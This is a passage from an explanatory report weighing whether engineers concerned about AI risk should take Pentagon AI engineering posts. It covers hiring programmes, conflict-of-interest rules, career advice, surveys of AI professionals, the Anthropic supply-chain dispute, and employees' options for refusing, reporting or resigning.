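- It does not cover the special problems of start-ups or the pay packages of top executives.

An engineer on leave from a start-up would therefore need separate advice. In *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, Kupor (2026) argued that the ruling was essential because nearly everyone the government wanted to recruit from industry had deferred pay, and making them give it up would be "unworkable".

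Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, objected in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) to people advising the government on AI while holding AI stock. He said "this would have been a no-go" in the Bush administration. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington asked whether such employees would serve the public or try to steer decisions towards their companies. An OPM spokesperson replied that the opinion gave "much-needed clarity" on deferred pay and would help the government recruit.

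This reply does not answer Painter's objection, which was about financial conflicts. The opinion settles a question about outside pay, and the Justice Department assumed that recusal would prevent conflicts. Recusal may be difficult in an office that works with AI from several partner companies, and the JEDI case showed that it depends on people being honest about their interests. The Mission Engineer post requires no financial disclosure, so much of the responsibility for avoiding conflicts falls on the employee.

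The problem is much smaller for an engineer who resigns from a company and sells its shares before starting. OPM expected the ruling to matter mainly for the managers, only three or four of whom were joining in late May.

### Other ways in

The Cyber Excepted Service is the Pentagon's own personnel system for civilian cyber jobs, and in principle the SIO can use it to hire people directly. But in July 2026 the Chief Digital and AI Office's careers page, *Build with us*, sent engineers to the shared War Force advertisement and did not mention the Cyber Excepted Service. Anyone who wants a direct appointment would have to ask the office whether it has any.

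Two other programmes are for senior people from industry. Business Operators for National Defense (BOND), which Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg launched, brings in executives to advise on how the Pentagon buys weapons and technology. A BOND post can lead to a powerful job. Sonu Shankar, who had spent nearly two decades at technology companies, became a BOND adviser in June 2026 and the department's second-ranking information officer in August (Harper, 2026, *Sonu Shankar appointed as Pentagon principal deputy CIO*).

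Members of Detachment 201, an Army Reserve unit, are military officers, not civilians on a tour. They advise Army leaders part-time and keep their company jobs. The first group of four included executives from Meta and Palantir, and three more people joined in June 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). Joining takes about six months, down from more than 18. The unit is not a realistic option for most engineers because its first two groups had only seven officers, all senior figures in technology.

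## Should an engineer worried about AI take such a post?

The answer depends mainly on what the engineer is worried about. Someone who thinks the military should not use AI at all has little reason to take one of these posts, because almost any project would help the military use it. Someone worried about catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of advanced AI, has a better case, but only for certain projects. The usual arguments for working inside government are about policy jobs, but War Force hires engineers.

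### The case for influence from inside

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice with a focus on risks from advanced AI, recommends government work in two guides. One of them, *The US AI policy landscape*, lists the Defense Department among its "especially promising options", along with the Commerce Department and the White House. The main reason is the Pentagon's power to decide how the military uses AI and to fund and deploy autonomous weapons.

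The other guide, 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, argues that carrying out a policy well is often harder than thinking of it. Its example is the opioid crisis. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, but deaths kept rising until 2022 because of illegal fentanyl. People inside government can notice when a policy doesn't fit the problem and act on it, and even junior staff can have influence because decision-makers often defer to experts.

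Some of the benefits outlast the job. Personal networks matter a great deal in Washington, and a security clearance makes its holder more competitive for other jobs that need one. 80,000 Hours also advises people to build expertise and contacts before a crisis puts an issue on the agenda. If a military AI system failed badly in 2029, for example, officials would probably turn first to people they already knew.

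But 80,000 Hours warns of "significant potential for harm" at the Defense Department and has recommended few jobs there. The two guides are compatible, since a powerful department gives its staff more chances to do both harm and good. Staff might make AI safety look like one party's cause, or give the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is. Government is slow to reverse its mistakes. The jobs can also be insecure and exhausting.

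Political association is a smaller problem for engineers than for political appointees, because term posts are formally non-partisan. But a later employer could still see two years in a programme called War Force as a sign of an engineer's politics.

### Does the case carry over to engineers?

The Pentagon has described the work in two ways that are hard to reconcile. According to Defense One, the War Force advertisement promised "unparalleled exposure to policymaking and national-scale impact". In July 2026 the Chief Digital and AI Office wrote on its careers page that it wanted "builders who care about shipped capability, not policy decks". The careers page is probably the better guide. The advertisement's examples of benefits include networking events and "CEO fireside chats", where recruits might meet powerful people but would not make decisions with them.

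An engineer would mostly influence how a system works, and much less what the Pentagon uses it for, but that can still matter. Suppose she connects a language model to the software that orders spare parts. She can let the model place orders by itself, or she can require a person to approve each one, keep a record of the model's suggestions, and test it on faulty data before anyone relies on it. Senior officials rarely make such choices, so whoever writes the software has to. This is probably the best argument for taking a post.

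However, she would have little say over whether another team later used the same model to help choose targets. War Force recruits have nothing like the DDS's old direct line to the Secretary. 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step into AI policy, because it takes so long to reach a senior position. War Force pays at a high grade, but someone who must leave after two to four years is unlikely to rise far enough to set policy.

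The Pentagon has recruited for AI safety work before. *Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning Strategy and Policy Technical Expert* is an undated job advertisement from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), one of the CDAO's predecessors. The centre wanted an adviser to help write department-wide policies on AI safety, security and testing, draft guidance from the Secretary, and prepare the department's positions for meetings led by the White House.

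That job was much closer to what 80,000 Hours recommends than the forward deployed engineer post. It was also harder to get, since the centre required a technical degree and preferred people with executive experience in industry. In July 2026 the AI office's careers page listed only the forward deployed engineer post. Other parts of the department may still advertise safety and testing posts on USAJOBS, and looking for one there is a better route than joining War Force in the hope that it leads to one.

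### The objection to military work

Opponents argue that a competent engineer makes weapons and targeting more effective, and so shares responsibility for the people they kill. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has spoken "very firmly against" its military uses. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports his worry that military organisations "put duty before morality".

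A related objection is that the work speeds up an arms race. When the United States fields better military AI, its rivals have more reason to hurry, and both sides have less time to test what they build. An engineer worried about catastrophic risk might object for this reason even if they don't mind other military work.

One reply is that rivals will build these systems anyway. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes this side in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which calls it existentially important to use AI to defend democracies against autocratic adversaries. The two sides disagree about whether stronger American systems would deter those adversaries or make them rush to build their own. One engineer would have little effect on the arms race either way, so it is a weaker reason to refuse a post than the direct use of that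 engineer's own work.

#### Would someone else do the work?

Supporters of taking a post also argue that refusing leaves the same systems to less careful people. In 2018 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, defended the company's bid for the JEDI cloud contract on similar grounds, saying that working with the Pentagon would let Microsoft join the debate about using new technology responsibly.

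Google tried refusing that same year. In 2017 the Pentagon had launched Project Maven, which used AI to detect and classify objects in images, and had given Google an 18-month contract to work on it. Thousands of employees signed a letter telling their chief executive that "Google should not be in the business of war", and several resigned. Google announced it would not renew the contract or support AI for weapons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called this a "big win for ethical AI principles".

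The protest changed Google's policy for some years, but the project went ahead without the company. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, and Vincent reports that the military's use of it has surged this year. Other technology companies competed for Pentagon contracts, and Google later returned to defence work, according to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025). Contract records obtained through a lawsuit show what Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, calls an "intimate relationship" between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

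This lesson is harder to apply to one engineer. The Pentagon is short of technical staff, so a post that one engineer turns down may stay empty for months. If the engineer accepts, the Pentagon may get work done that it otherwise would not. So supporters cannot easily argue both that a careful engineer would make a large difference from inside and that the engineer's work would add nothing to the military's abilities.

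Some opponents would refuse the post even if someone else were certain to fill it. One person surveyed by Aiken and colleagues described much of the Pentagon's work as "basically pointless murder" and would not take part "under any circumstances."

### What other AI professionals think

Between March and May 2020, Aiken and her co-authors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at US companies, and 160 replied. Of those who gave a general view of Pentagon-funded AI projects, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter were negative.

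How the technology would be used mattered more than who was paying for it. Aiken and colleagues described different hypothetical contracts to different respondents. Of those asked about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing to do the work, compared with 42% of those asked about augmented-reality headsets for US soldiers in combat. These percentages are rough because each group had only about 20 people, and a headset is very different from an autonomous weapon.

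About 65% of respondents wrote something about doing good as the most convincing reason to do such work, and 59% wrote about causing harm as the most convincing reason against it. Just under half chose the ability to influence the Pentagon from a list of personal benefits. The Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, but 67% did not know of them, and more than half said the principles made no difference to their willingness to do such work.

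The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran a larger survey in 2021 with 1,178 replies. Most respondents were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. CSET later compared the two surveys and found a similar pattern.

Both surveys had low response rates (4% for CSET's and 1.1% for RAND's), and people who answer a survey about the Pentagon may differ from those who ignore it. CSET's covered company projects and RAND's covered uses of AI, so neither measured interest in a government job. Both predate ChatGPT and the events of 2026, so opinions may have changed a lot since then.

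### What the Anthropic dispute changed

Anthropic was the first company to put an advanced AI model on the government's classified networks. Its contracts barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the terms.

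Amodei refused on 26 February. He argued that the law has not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital for defence, but considered today's AI too unreliable for them. As far as he knew, neither limit had slowed the military's use of Claude.

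The best argument for the Pentagon is that officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who makes this argument, wrote that a company can decline the government's business but cannot expect to become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. They disagreed about whether a supplier may rule out certain uses in advance.

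The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which let it exclude the company from defence contracts. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the ban covers the use of Claude as a direct part of work for the department, not everything that defence contractors do with it. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of September, the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers by October.

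Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the results so far conflict:

- **California:** A federal judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said in early September that the designation still stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.
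- **Washington:** A federal appeals court, ruling under a different law, sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The full court had not decided by 20 November whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects that it will, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

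The dispute made it riskier for an engineer considering a Pentagon job to rely on AI companies to limit what the military does with their models. Under "any lawful use" terms, the remaining limits are the law and the department's own policies, which its leaders can change. An engineer who thinks some lawful uses are wrong can expect to encounter such uses on the job.

The dispute also strengthens one argument for joining. If suppliers no longer decide whether a model is reliable enough for a task, people inside the Pentagon have to, and some of them should understand how these models fail. But an engineer has far less bargaining power than Anthropic did, and the Pentagon replaced Anthropic within months.

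### Catastrophic risk or military AI as such?

An engineer focused on catastrophic risk should compare the post with other ways of working on it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tests advanced models for possible misuse and loss of human control. That work is much closer to the problem than most War Force duties. Fellowships such as Horizon and TechCongress can place people in policy jobs quickly. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who expect the most important AI decisions within three to five years should favour work that involves AI early on.

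By that standard, a Pentagon post makes sense if the project involves testing advanced AI, securing it or keeping people in control of it. It could also suit someone who wants a long career in national security and needs the clearance. Two years of connecting databases would bring contacts and a credential but would do little to reduce the risk from AI.

Someone opposed to military AI as such has a simpler decision, because even a harmless project like better administrative software makes the military more effective. They could instead work on the issue from outside, for example at an advocacy group or for the congressional committees that oversee military AI.

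Many people object only to particular uses. Fully autonomous weapons are an "edge case" among the military's many uses of AI, according to *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries. An engineer who would work on medical records but not on targeting could reasonably take a post, but needs to know the project first. Since turning down a tentative offer can end the whole application, the interview is the time to ask:

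- What is the system for, and who will use it?
- Who can approve a new use for it later?
- Who tests it, and can they delay its release?
- Can the office move the engineer to another project?

Classification may prevent full answers. The last question matters most to someone with firm limits, because they may find the first project acceptable but not the second.

### Accountability and ways to object

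Outsiders now find it harder to tell who runs the Pentagon's AI programmes. In late November 2026 the SIO's website listed only two leaders: Cameron Stanley, who oversees the office, and his deputy, Andy Mapes. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was in charge of the Maven Smart System. An anonymous source told Vincent that its director, Colonel Molly Solsbury, had left the post and that several other senior jobs were empty.

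Savan Kong, formerly the department's first chief experience officer, said that new leaders often reorganise, but "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail." A former military official warned that secrecy raises the risk of AI misuse. Engineers inside the office will know their managers, so the missing names matter more to Congress and the public. Empty senior posts are a bigger problem for staff, because a worried engineer may find that nobody above their manager has the authority to act.

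An engineer who objects to a task can refuse it, report it or resign. Federal law protects employees who refuse an order to break a law, rule or regulation. It generally does not protect those who refuse a lawful order on moral grounds, so an engineer could be fired for refusing to work on a use that Anthropic ruled out, if that use was legal. Employees outside the competitive service usually need two years of service before they can appeal a dismissal, unless they have veterans' preference, so someone on a two-year tour normally could not appeal.

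Whistleblower law protects an engineer who reports evidence of illegal conduct, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or a specific danger to public safety, but not one who merely disagrees with a lawful policy. An engineer can take a concern to the department's inspector general, and must use this or another authorised channel if the concern involves classified information. Going public is riskier. Pete Waterman was temporarily placed on leave over his post about Tech Force hiring. By contrast, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief in March 2026 supporting Anthropic, a competitor.

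Resigning is the most dependable option, because a civilian can leave at any time. It ends the engineer's part in the work but may not change the work. Google gave way to thousands of employees acting together, but when DDS staff resigned in 2025, the Pentagon said another office would take over. Someone who resigns from classified work must still keep its secrets, and may be unable to explain the decision in public. It helps to decide before the first day which tasks would be a reason to leave, and to save enough money to do it.
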